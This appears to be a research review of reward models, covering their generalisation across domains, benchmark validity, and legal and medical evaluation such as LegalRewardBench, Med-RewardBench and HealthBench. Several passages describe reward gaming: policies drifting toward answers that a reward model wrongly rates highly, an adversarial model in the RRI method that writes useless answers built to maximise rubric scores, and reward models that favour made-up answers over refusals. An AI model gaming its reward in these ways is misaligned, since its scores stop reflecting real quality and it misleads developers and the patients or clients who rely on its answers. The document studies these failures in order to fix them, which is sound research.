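In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues turned each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, into three types of reward model, using the same 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The generative type is given an answer and asked whether it is correct, and its score is the probability of the word "Yes". It does not write a critique. The table shows pairwise accuracy, averaged over the six language models and three training runs.

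| Test, after training on chat | Discriminative | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chat answers | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| The same answers, paraphrased | 68.7% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| Translated into French | 64.5% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| Translated into Spanish | 66.2% | 67.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 56.5% | 59.3% |
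| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 78.6% | 83.0% |

The discriminative models beat the implicit ones by about 11 points on new chat answers and on paraphrases. Their lead shrinks to 3 points in French and 5 in Spanish, and disappears on RewardMATH. On RewardBench, the implicit models are 22 points ahead in mathematics and 8 in code.

Changes of wording lowered the accuracy of implicit models no more than that of discriminative ones, though Razin and colleagues call implicit models less robust to such changes. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points for both types, and translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the discriminative models but only 3 for the implicit ones. Most of the accuracy gap between the two types was already present on ordinary chat. Razin and colleagues attribute that gap to wording too, since new chat answers also use different words from the training answers.

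The experiment in the other direction used 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions from RewardMATH as training data.

| Test, after training on mathematics | Discriminative | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Chat | 48.7% | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 60.4% | 64.5% | 74.0% |

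On RewardBench mathematics, the implicit models scored 73.7% after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on mathematics, so the chat-trained models probably did not have better mathematical ability than the discriminative ones. Razin and colleagues do not settle the cause, but the correct and incorrect solutions in RewardBench may differ in some superficial way that favoured the chat-trained implicit models.

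For the discriminative models, the choice of training data mattered far more than the type of model. Training on the mathematics pairs raised their accuracy on RewardBench mathematics from about chance to 98.8%, but their accuracy on chat fell to about chance.

Liu and colleagues compared implicit and discriminative reward models trained on the same four preference datasets, and the implicit models scored 2 to 5 points higher on RM-Bench with each dataset. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Razin and colleagues' results, because mathematics and code make up two of RM-Bench's four domains. Without their reference probabilities, the implicit models' accuracy fell to between 45% and 54%, possibly because a long answer almost always has a lower probability than a short one.

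### Discriminative or generative?

Razin and colleagues' results give little reason to choose between discriminative and generative reward models for a new field. After training on chat, the discriminative and generative models averaged 66.5% and 66.6% on the paraphrased and translated answers, and 62.1% and 61.6% on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, the generative models still did slightly better on chat, but at 54% they would be of little use there.

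The evidence is mixed on whether generative models that write out their reasoning generalise better. RM-R1-32B reasons in writing but scores well below the much smaller Skywork model. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that Rubric-RM-8B, another generative model, averages 76.9 on RewardBench and 54.4 on RewardBench 2 without the ties. In Malik and colleagues' comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8 in mathematics, against 77.6 for the Skywork model, but 80.5 on staying on topic, against Skywork's 98.4. These models differ in size and training data as well as type.

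The underlying language model also affects which fields a reward model is good at. Malik and colleagues turned several language models into reward models using the same combined preference data. The one built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.6 in mathematics, while one built on a Llama model ten times its size scored slightly lower, at 69.9. Qwen's language models are themselves strong at mathematics. A developer choosing a base for a reward model should therefore check how well the language model performs in the intended field.

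### Combining specialists

A developer who needs a reward model for several fields can mix the training data. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, every base model scored higher on average when trained on two general preference datasets combined than on either alone. But training for one field can reduce accuracy in another.

*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a generative reward model that writes a critique before choosing between two answers. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its RewardBench accuracy from 86.6% to 96.4% in mathematics and from 86.8% to 91.6% in code, but lowered it from 71.9% to 68.9% in safety. Adding code and safety data to the training mix raised safety accuracy to 82.2% but reduced mathematics accuracy to 92.6%.

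Su and colleagues blame two features of training on mixed data. Updates that help one field can undo progress in another, and the reward depends only on the final verdict, so a good critique and a careless one earn the same if both pick the right answer. Their method, RM-OPD, has two stages:

1. Train three separate specialists, for mathematics, code and safety.
2. Have a single general model write critiques in all three fields, and use the relevant specialist to assess every token.

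The training signal for each token is ln(p_specialist / p_general). If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the general model gives it 0.2, the signal is ln 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more probable. If the probabilities are reversed, the signal is about −1.1 and training makes the token less probable.

Mathematics critiques are long, so they made up 63% of the tokens, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. Su and colleagues therefore weighted the fields equally. Without this correction, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety but hardly changed in mathematics. Su and colleagues also gave each specialist written criteria for its field, which the general model did not see. The criteria raised average accuracy by 1.7 points but made the critiques about a quarter longer.

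The table shows average accuracy on 16 tests in the three fields, for reward models built on two different 7-billion-parameter language models.

| Reward model | Built on Qwen2.5 | Built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| One model, mixed data | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| One model, RM-OPD | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Separate specialists | 77.4% | 75.1% |

RM-OPD beat ordinary mixed training by 3 to 4 points with both language models, but it beat the separate specialists only with DeepSeek, by one point.

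The benefits are less certain outside the three fields. After training on tens of thousands of examples from mathematics, code and safety, RM-OPD scored 60.98% on RM-Bench chat pairs with matching styles, compared with 58.14% for mixed training and 59.43% for the model before any of this training. RM-OPD's gain over the original model amounts to only six of the 387 comparisons, which could easily be chance.

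On creative writing, RM-OPD was right more often than mixed training when picking the best of several answers (52.3% against 47.0%), but it scored lower on pairs of answers (64.96% against 67.72%).

Both results can be true if RM-OPD's errors fall on fewer prompts. Suppose there are ten prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones, which makes 30 pairs. A reward model that makes one error on each of six prompts gets 80% of the pairs right but picks the best answer for only four prompts. Another that makes three errors on each of three prompts gets 70% of the pairs right but picks the best answer for seven. Su and colleagues don't test this explanation. Either way, developers should use the test that matches their intended use, since pairwise accuracy and best-of-n selection may favour different models.

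### Does a benchmark score predict usefulness?

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts fairly reliably how well it does at best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, code and factual knowledge, and had 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. Its mathematics score predicted the quality of its choices in mathematics and code especially well.

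This correlation depends on the answers varying in quality. Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write them. When they used stronger models, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model mattered less. The correlation was also lower on a test of obscure facts and a test of instruction following.

The correlation also depends on including bad reward models. Malik and colleagues publish results for 17 models, three of which they deliberately spoiled by reversing training labels. The correlation for best-of-n selection works out at about 0.92 across all 17, but 0.66 across the 14 normal ones. The benchmark is therefore better at ruling out bad reward models than at choosing between decent ones.

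The benchmark can be misleading for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used the same 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The best-of-n and PPO columns are averages over different sets of tasks, so scores can only be meaningfully compared within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n selection | After PPO |
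|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three spoiled models from the Tulu family | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, with different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine well-matched models, a 19-point difference on RewardBench 2 had almost no effect on the PPO result. The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing answers, but they barely improved the language model in training. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about 0.72 across all 17 models, but about −0.72 when the three spoiled models are excluded.

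Malik and colleagues found that, for PPO to succeed, the reward model should come from the same family as the language model it trains, and its own training prompts should resemble those used in PPO. Not meeting the first condition did more harm. They found similar failures with RewardBench, RM-Bench and a third benchmark, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2. All the PPO runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how far the result applies to other models.

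It is also unclear why the family matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, but did not show that this causes the failure. More generally, best-of-n selection chooses from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the answers to raise their scores. Reinforcement learning can therefore push the language model towards unusual answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly, and a benchmark may contain few such answers.

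Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart two scores are. This matters in reinforcement learning because a reward model that ranks answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores provides only a weak signal to the language model. Razin and colleagues found that discriminative models separated chat answers by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for implicit models.

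Other studies have found weak or unstable links between benchmark scores and the results of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among top models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the results of training. According to *UXBench Pro* (2026), RMB's developers found that pairwise accuracy on their 49-scenario benchmark was only weakly correlated with the quality of the trained model. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and performance after PPO, which they describe as strong, but it comes from only four reward models and has a p-value of 0.07. RewardBench's correlation in the same test was 0.21.

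Malik and colleagues recommend that developers who use PPO take the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own language model, with prompts like the ones they plan to use, instead of using the high-scoring model itself. This requires preference data and the ability to train a reward model, which a hospital or law firm may not have. Choosing among several drafts is easier, because an existing reward model can do it without further training.

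## Can reward models judge legal and medical answers?

The best general-purpose language models match law students' preferences between legal answers about as often as the students match each other. In medicine, automatic graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree among themselves, provided that physicians have first written down what a good answer must contain. Models do much worse when they have to choose the better of two answers about a medical image without such criteria.

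Nearly all of this evidence concerns the accuracy of the reward model itself. Only two of the experiments below measure whether an assistant's answers improve. One is a small test of answer selection in Chinese law, and the other tests a training method called RRI.

### Comparing answers about Chinese law

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 share the name LegalRewardBench. Huang, Zhou and colleagues built the one in *LegalRewardBench* from Chinese legal tasks, and Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built the one in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* from Australian criminal law.

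The Chinese benchmark has 1,331 pairs of answers to 41 kinds of task, from reciting a statute to predicting a prison sentence or drafting an indictment. About 30 language models wrote the answers. Huang and colleagues then labelled them in three steps:

1. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each question, which is a list of what a good answer must contain, using a reference answer as a guide.
2. A Gemini model scored most of the answers against the rubrics, and fixed rules scored the rest. The researchers paired answers whose scores were at least 10% apart.
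3. Five master's students in law checked the pairs. Only pairs where the student agreed with the automatic scores stayed in the benchmark.

Each general language model received both answers and a prompt to choose the better one, so it acted as a generative reward model without further training. The table gives pairwise accuracy for some of the models.

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General model, prompted | 86.9% |
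| GPT-5.5 | General model, prompted | 83.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | General model, prompted | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Trained generative reward model | 78.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Trained discriminative reward model | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | General model, prompted | 75.7% |
| LegalOne 8B | Legal language model, prompted | 74.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7's score may be close to the highest meaningful one, because two students who independently judged 5% of the pairs agreed 84% of the time, excluding ties. With 1,331 pairs, chance can also move a score by about two points in either direction.

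Huang and colleagues conclude that general models are the most robust legal reward models and that preferences learned from general data hardly transfer to law. The first conclusion fits the top of the table, where general models lead, but those models are also far larger than the trained reward models. Comparing each trained reward model with the language model it was built on gives a different result.

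| Language model | Prompted | After reward-model training on general data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2% | 71.4% (Skywork-Reward-V2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 70.9% (Skywork-Reward-V2) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.8% | 68.2% (RM-R1) |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 78.1% (Skywork-Reward-V2) |

Training helped in all four cases, though three of the gains are small, so general preferences transfer to Chinese law to some extent. The choice of language model matters more, since Skywork's Qwen3 version beats its Llama 3.1 version by 7 points. The Llama version is near the top of the general benchmarks, so those benchmarks would have been a poor guide for a Chinese law firm choosing a reward model.

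Legal training alone did not make LegalOne a good judge of legal answers. It picked the better answer in 83.5% of the pairs testing legal knowledge, 7 percentage points more than Qwen3 8B, but in only 54.8% of the pairs testing legal writing, such as indictments, where Qwen3 8B scored 70.6%.

A reward model could also do better than chance on the benchmark simply by favouring longer answers. The better answer is on average a third longer than the worse one, and almost twice as long in the decision tasks, which include sentence prediction.

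### Reference answers and rubrics

Giving the reward model a reference answer helped far more than asking it to reason for longer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.7%, Qwen3 14B's from 77.8% to 86.1% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 86.9% to 91.8%. The effect was largest on questions with a definite answer, such as decision tasks, where GPT-5.2 rose from 78.9% to 93.9%. In legal writing, where many drafts can be good, GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 became less accurate with the reference.

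These gains probably overstate the benefit, because the annotators used the same reference answers to write the rubrics behind the labels. The method also requires a reference answer, which a lawyer with a new case doesn't have, so it is more useful for training an assistant on questions with known answers, such as past examinations.

Rubrics are an alternative when no reference exists, but writing them takes experts' time. Huang and colleagues had the reward models write their own rubrics before comparing the answers. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.3 points for four of the five models but fell from 80.7% to 71.8% for Kimi K2.5. The researchers suggest that rubrics written by models tend to list general virtues, such as clarity and completeness, and omit the legal point that separates the two answers.

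Written reasoning made little difference to accuracy. Turning it on raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points for four models and lowered it by 0.9 points for a fifth model. All of these differences could be due to chance.

### Choosing the best of four legal answers

Huang and colleagues also tested whether more accurate reward models pick better answers. Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each of 100 questions, 50 from each of two Chinese legal benchmarks. Ten reward models then each picked one answer per question. The reward models ranked in almost the same order by the quality of their picks as by their accuracy on LegalRewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

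The gains were much less impressive than the correlation. Without selection, answers scored 51.0 on average. The answers Claude Opus 4.5 picked scored 54.3, and those picked by Skywork's Qwen3 version scored 52.4. An older Skywork model's picks scored slightly worse than answers without selection.

Some models next to each other in the ranking differ by less than 0.2 points, so repeating the test with another 100 questions could easily change their order. The ten models' accuracy also ranges from 67% to 85%, and a spread that wide makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The test supports using LegalRewardBench to avoid poor reward models, but it can't show which of two good ones is better. It also involved no training, and reward models that are good at selection can still be bad for reinforcement learning, as Malik and colleagues found with general tasks.

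### Does training on legal pairs help?

To test whether legal data would produce a better reward model, Huang and colleagues collected about 39,000 pairs of answers, 33,000 from judicial examinations and 6,000 from an existing legal dataset. Two language models wrote six answers to each question. GPT-5.2 scored the answers against a reference answer, and the researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They then used these pairs to train discriminative and generative reward models, with two language models as the starting points.

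| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Prompting with a reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Discriminative, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Discriminative, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Generative, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Generative, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |

Huang and colleagues call the gains from training "limited and inconsistent" and recommend prompting a strong general model instead. The gains were inconsistent, but not all of them were small. Qwen3 8B gained 3 points as a generative reward model and lost 3 as a discriminative one, while Qwen2.5 7B gained 5 to 7 points from the full dataset, about as much as it gained from a reference answer.

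The two discriminative models trained on the full dataset reached almost the same accuracy, although the language models they were built on started 10 points apart. One explanation is that a scoring head makes little use of a language model's ability to work through a comparison in writing. Accuracy would then depend mostly on the training pairs, which helps a weak model but hurts a strong one.

But the discriminative design can't be the whole problem. Skywork's reward model is also discriminative and built on Qwen3 8B, and it scored 78.1% after training on general data, 5 points more than the discriminative model trained on legal data. Skywork's developers had about a thousand times as many pairs. The legal pairs were also narrow, since most came from examinations and only two models wrote the answers, whereas the benchmark has practical tasks and answers from about 30 models. A more natural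 experiment would be to train Skywork's model further on the legal pairs.

The recommendation to prompt a strong general model still holds for firms that can use any model, and even for many that must keep case files on their own computers. An open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, reached 79.3% with prompting alone, level with the best 8-billion-parameter model trained on legal pairs.

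### Answers that must follow from retrieved law

Many legal AI assistants search a collection of statutes and judgments, then answer from the passages they find. Their answers have to follow from those passages, and they should decline to answer when the passages don't settle the question.

General reward models can be very bad at recognising when an assistant should refuse to answer because the supplied documents don't contain enough information. Franzone and colleagues tested an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark of answers based on supplied documents. When the documents were insufficient, the model preferred the refusal in only 2% of pairs. An assistant trained with such a reward model would learn to make up an answer instead of refusing.

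For their legal benchmark, Franzone and colleagues took 100 expert-written questions about the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. They paired each question with several sets of ten passages and had four language models respond. Half the sets included the passage that answers the question, and the other half had only irrelevant or misleading passages. The researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to label the responses, then used the labels to form 1,220 pairs, ranking the two responses in each by fixed rules. If the passages contained the answer, any attempt to answer beat a refusal. Between two attempts, the better-supported one won, with ties decided by correctness and then completeness. If the passages did not contain the answer, a refusal beat any attempt.

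No lawyer checked these labels. When three other language models labelled the same answers, the same answer still ranked higher in 91.7% of the pairs. The lack of legal review matters less for the 78% of pairs that depend only on whether the model tried to answer, which is easy to see. The labels are more doubtful for the 263 pairs that depend on support, correctness or completeness.

The reward models in this study are implicit and score an answer by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities. Each logarithm is negative, so every extra token lowers the score, which can favour shorter answers regardless of their quality.

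In pairs where the passages contain the answer but one model wrongly refused, the good answer has about 94 tokens and the refusal about 11. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the typical token has a probability of 0.8 in the answer and 0.5 in the refusal.

| | Tokens | Log-probability per token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 94 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 | −21.0 |
| Wrong refusal | 11 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 | −7.6 |

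The refusal has the higher sum, although its typical token is much less likely under the language model. The good answer would score higher only if its typical token had a probability above 0.92. The same bias helps when the passages lack the answer, because the short refusal is then correct.

Franzone and colleagues scored their legal test by the average per token, which removes this direct effect. But they trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the sums to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. So they also had a language model, Ministral 8B, write a longer version of the shorter answer in the unbalanced pairs. The table gives accuracy on 280 rewritten pairs.

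| Training data | Gemma 2 2B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General pairs from ContextualJudgeBench | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Original legal pairs | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General and original legal pairs | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General and length-balanced legal pairs | 81.4% | 84.9% |

The general pairs helped more than the original legal ones, which suggests that checking an answer against documents is partly a general skill. The difference is uncertain because each score has a margin of about 6 points and the general training set was larger, with 1,600 pairs compared with 940 legal ones.

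The jump to 84.9% is far too large to be chance, but it probably overstates what the models learned about law. Ministral rewrote both the training and the test pairs with the same instructions, so a model could learn to recognise the rewriting. The instructions also had Ministral replace short refusals that were wrong with confident answers that ignored the passages. Refusals in the rewritten pairs are therefore mostly correct, and a reward model that always preferred them would rarely lose points.

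Results on ContextualJudgeBench, whose test pairs Ministral did not rewrite, support this suspicion. Ministral 8B scored 56.8% before training and 73.7% after training on the general pairs and the original legal pairs. Replacing the original legal pairs with length-balanced ones did not improve this score (72.7%), although it added 19 points on the rewritten legal test.

Franzone and colleagues also tested the trained models on American law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, Ministral's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it answered "yes" almost every time, so it was right on all the questions whose correct answer was "yes" but only 0.3% of those whose correct answer was "no". After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions. This is a real improvement, because merely switching to "no" would have lowered accuracy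 on the "yes" questions by as much as it raised accuracy on the "no" questions.

On 117 bar examination questions, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, but the confidence intervals largely overlap (47–65% and 52–69%). Two larger Qwen models gained less than 3 points on either test. The ability to read a statute and check a conclusion against it may transfer between countries more easily than the reasoning needed for bar questions, but one model's result is weak evidence for that.

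### Comparing medical answers

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RewardBench*, tested reward models on 1,026 medical questions about images, such as scans and pictures of tissue samples. For each question, they randomly picked two answers from a set generated by 12 models, and three general practitioners chose between them on six qualities, including accuracy, relevance and creativity.

| Model | Agreement with the doctors |
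|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 68.9% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.5% |
| MedDr 40B (medical) | 57.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B (medical) | 55.6% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B (medical) | 54.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 52.2% |

The medical models did little better than chance as judges. As with LegalOne, training a model to answer questions in a field did little to improve its ability to compare answers.

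Ding and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL 7B on 10,000 other medical questions. Its agreement rose from 52.2% to 57.5% with supervised training on the 72-billion-parameter version's output, and to 54.9% with DPO, which used the large model's answers as preferred and a 2-billion-parameter model's as rejected. The DPO gain is within the margin of error, though they call the improvement substantial. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a newer general model of the same size, did better than both trained versions without this training.

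The low medical scores don't show that medicine is harder to judge than law. The Chinese legal pairs had to differ clearly in quality, whereas the medical pairs were random and may often be two good answers or two bad ones. Doctors' views on which answer is more creative are also a matter of taste. The models tested are old, and current ones would probably do better.

### Checking medical reasoning step by step

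A reward model can also check each step of an answer's reasoning. This matters in medicine because a correct diagnosis can be based on an invented test result, which the next doctor may rely on. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a text-only test of this ability. To build it, the researchers had language models insert errors into 6,500 correct chains of medical reasoning, for example by changing a number, ignoring an allergy or deleting a safety check. A team of 86 physicians reviewed the data.

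The main measure is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. The best of 20 prompted models, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4%. Qwen3 8B reached 86.6% after training on 6,870 other questions built in the same way. The physicians' review of the training data raised the share of errors found by 6.6 points and reduced false alarms on error-free chains from 5.6% to 2.1%.

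This gain is much larger than the one Huang and colleagues got from 39,000 legal pairs. Labels on every step contain more information than one preference per pair, and physicians corrected these labels. But the training and test errors came from the same process, so part of the gain may come from learning how language models insert errors.

Even the trained model missed nearly half of the errors where a necessary earlier step was missing and about a third of those where a safety check was. Missing steps are harder to spot than false statements, and Wu and colleagues found that omissions caused most of the severe errors in AI medical advice.

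Transfer between fields was uneven. Without further training, the medical model beat six of nine mathematics-trained reward models on each of two tests of mathematical reasoning. But Zheng and colleagues report that the mathematics-trained models missed most clinical errors.

### Grading against physicians' criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench scores each answer against a set of criteria instead of comparing answers with each other. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, each worth positive or negative points. A language model grades each answer by deciding which criteria it meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total positive points available. For example, if 20 positive points are available and an answer earns 13 but makes an error worth −5, its score is (13 − 5) / 20,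 or 0.40.

Studies usually report agreement between graders and physicians as macro F1. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that this is the plain average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". If physicians consider 80 of 100 criteria met, a grader that always answers "met" agrees with them 80% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.44.

HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro F1 of 0.71 against physicians, close to the agreement between physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Google's open Gemma 4 31B on 29,511 of these judgements and found a macro F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for individual physicians judged against their colleagues. A hospital could therefore run a grader of about this quality on its own computers. Its scores would not be comparable with published ones, however, because Gemma is more lenient than GPT-4.1 on some kinds of criteria and stricter on others.

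Newer graders scored higher in *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan. Nine grader configurations had F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851, while two physicians judging the same answers agreed at 0.756. The researchers compared the graders with labels that a group had settled after discussion, but compared the physicians with each other before any discussion. A single physician would probably also agree better with the settled labels, so these scores do not show that the graders are better than doctors.

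Errors on individual criteria add up in the score for a whole answer. The best grader's score was off by 0.144 on average, where a perfect answer scores 1. An error of that size is tolerable when averaging over many conversations, but it could easily reverse the order of two similar answers in best-of-n selection.

These figures measure whether a grader applies a criterion correctly, but the criterion may be wrong. Hisada and colleagues found that over a third of the problems they corrected in their final checks came from HealthBench's criteria. One criterion deducted 8 points for recommending appropriate first aid. In another conversation, one criterion awarded 7 points for advice to stop a drug and another deducted 10 points for the same advice.

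Criteria can also be right in one country and wrong in another. In a chest pain case originally from Brazil, Claude Opus 5.5 told a Japanese user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The answer scored 0.51 on criteria translated directly into Japanese, partly because they required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 on criteria that Japanese physicians had adapted.

On conversations that were the same in both versions, the grader changed 17.7% of its verdicts when a criterion was reworded. It changed 7.3% when nothing was different, so the rewording accounts for roughly 10 percentage points. The ranking of 18 language models stayed much the same because gains and losses partly cancelled out. A hospital using the scores to choose between assistants might therefore never notice the problem, but if it used them to train an assistant, it would teach the assistant to give the wrong emergency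 number.

### Can medical rewards improve legal and financial answers?

Writing criteria for every training question takes a great deal of expert time. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, describe a method, RRI, that has language models write both the questions and the rubrics. It tests each rubric before using it:

1. A model writes a medical question and a rubric, drawing on medical reference texts.
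2. A second model sees the rubric and writes an answer that earns as many points as possible while being as useless as possible.
3. Another answer comes from a model that has not seen the rubric and tries to be helpful.
4. If the helpful answer does not win by at least 0.20, a model revises the rubric, up to twice.
5. The assistant trains by reinforcement learning, with the rubric scores as its reward.

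The main results are about the assistant, and the researchers did not measure how often the rubrics agree with physicians. On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 physician-written tasks, Qwen3.6 27B scored 0.374 before training, 0.392 after training with untested rubrics and 0.516 after RRI.

Although its training tasks were medical, the same assistant also improved on PRBench Hard, a set of 550 legal and financial tasks with expert-written rubrics. Its score rose from 0.189 to 0.255, with gains of 7.4 points in finance and 5.6 in law. Training with untested medical rubrics raised the score by only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from repairing the rubrics or from RRI's other improvements to the training tasks.

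It is less clear what carried over. The assistant is unlikely to have learned securities law from medical questions, but it may have learned habits that help in any profession, such as committing to specific claims and supporting them. It may also have become better at using what it found through web search, which the PRBench test allowed. A score of 0.255 is still low, since an answer that met every positive criterion and made none of the listed errors would score 1. These results don't show that a medical reward model can judge legal answers, because experts in law and finance wrote the PRBench criteria.

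Dai and colleagues also give the most detailed account of how rubrics written by models fail. Almost 99% of the rubrics could be gamed when first written. In one example, an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat needs advice on preventing a stroke. The original rubric gave high scores to answers that miscalculated the patient's stroke risk and recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without justification. After criteria for these errors were added, the average reward for the assistant's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

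The researchers examined 12,147 cases from medical, legal, financial and scientific training in which a language model that had not seen the rubric judged the higher-scoring answer to be worse. In a third of them, the higher-scoring answer contained something wrong or unsafe that no criterion penalised. Loosely worded criteria caused another 29%, for example by asking only that an answer "mentions" a topic. In 14%, the rubric was wrong or out of date, or insisted on one of several defensible conventions. No more than 1% occurred because the rubric left out a requirement for useful content.

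A hospital or law firm that writes its own rubrics should therefore put more effort into writing penalties for likely errors than into lengthening the list of what to include. Revising a rubric reduces gaming but doesn't eliminate it. After the first revision, the adversarial model still found a new way to game the rubric in 247 of 293 cases.

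## How should a classifier or reward model be tested before use in a new domain?

A developer should test the model on messages from the setting where it will be used, with labels from experts in the field. For a safety classifier, the test must separately measure how many unsafe messages it misses and how often it flags safe ones. False alarms often determine whether a classifier is usable, because almost all real messages are safe.

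The example below is an invented hospital whose assistant answers patients' questions about medicines.

### Agreeing on the labels

The hospital first writes its policy with clinicians, including examples of what each rule allows and forbids. For instance, the assistant may repeat the dose printed on a leaflet but may not tell a particular patient to change a dose. The policy should also state what happens after a flag, since wrongly blocking an answer does more harm than wrongly adding a helpline number.

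Two clinicians then label the same 200 messages independently. Suppose they both call 40 unsafe and 140 safe, and disagree about the other 20, of which each calls ten unsafe. They agree on 90% of messages. Two people who each labelled a random quarter of the messages unsafe would agree on 62.5% (0.25² + 0.75²), so Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.73.

Raw agreement is misleading when unsafe messages are rare. If the two clinicians each flag two of the 200 messages but never the same one, they still agree on 98% of the messages.

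The rate at which clinicians agree with each other is a practical upper limit on the classifier's agreement with them. If a classifier matches one clinician on 96% of messages but a second clinician matches the first on only 90%, the classifier has probably learned some of the first clinician's habits as well as the policy. The hospital can raise the limit by discussing the disagreements, rewriting the rules that caused them and repeating the comparison on new messages.

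Having several annotators also helps catch careless labelling. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), one of three physicians labelled 87.8% of one set of answers unsafe but only 5.8% of another, and gave almost identical reasons for 79 of the 90 answers in the first set. The researchers excluded those labels. The other two physicians agreed on 97.1% of the answers in that set that they could judge.

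### Collecting the messages

The hospital needs three kinds of messages.

| Kind | Where they come from | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Incident reports, searches of past messages, cases written by clinicians | 400 | Measure recall |
| Borderline | Legitimate questions that sound dangerous, and harmful ones that sound innocent | 400 | Find rules that the classifier misapplies |
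| Ordinary | A random sample of the hospital's own messages | 4,000 | Measure the false positive rate |

A random sample contains too few harmful messages to measure recall. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 4,000 includes only about four. *TherapyGym* (2026) had this problem when testing its automated judge of therapy chatbots, because none of its 116 dialogues contained improper medical advice. The researchers inserted such advice into 30 dialogues and report that the judge detected it reliably. This is better than no test, but the inserted sentences came from templates, and real violations may be more varied.

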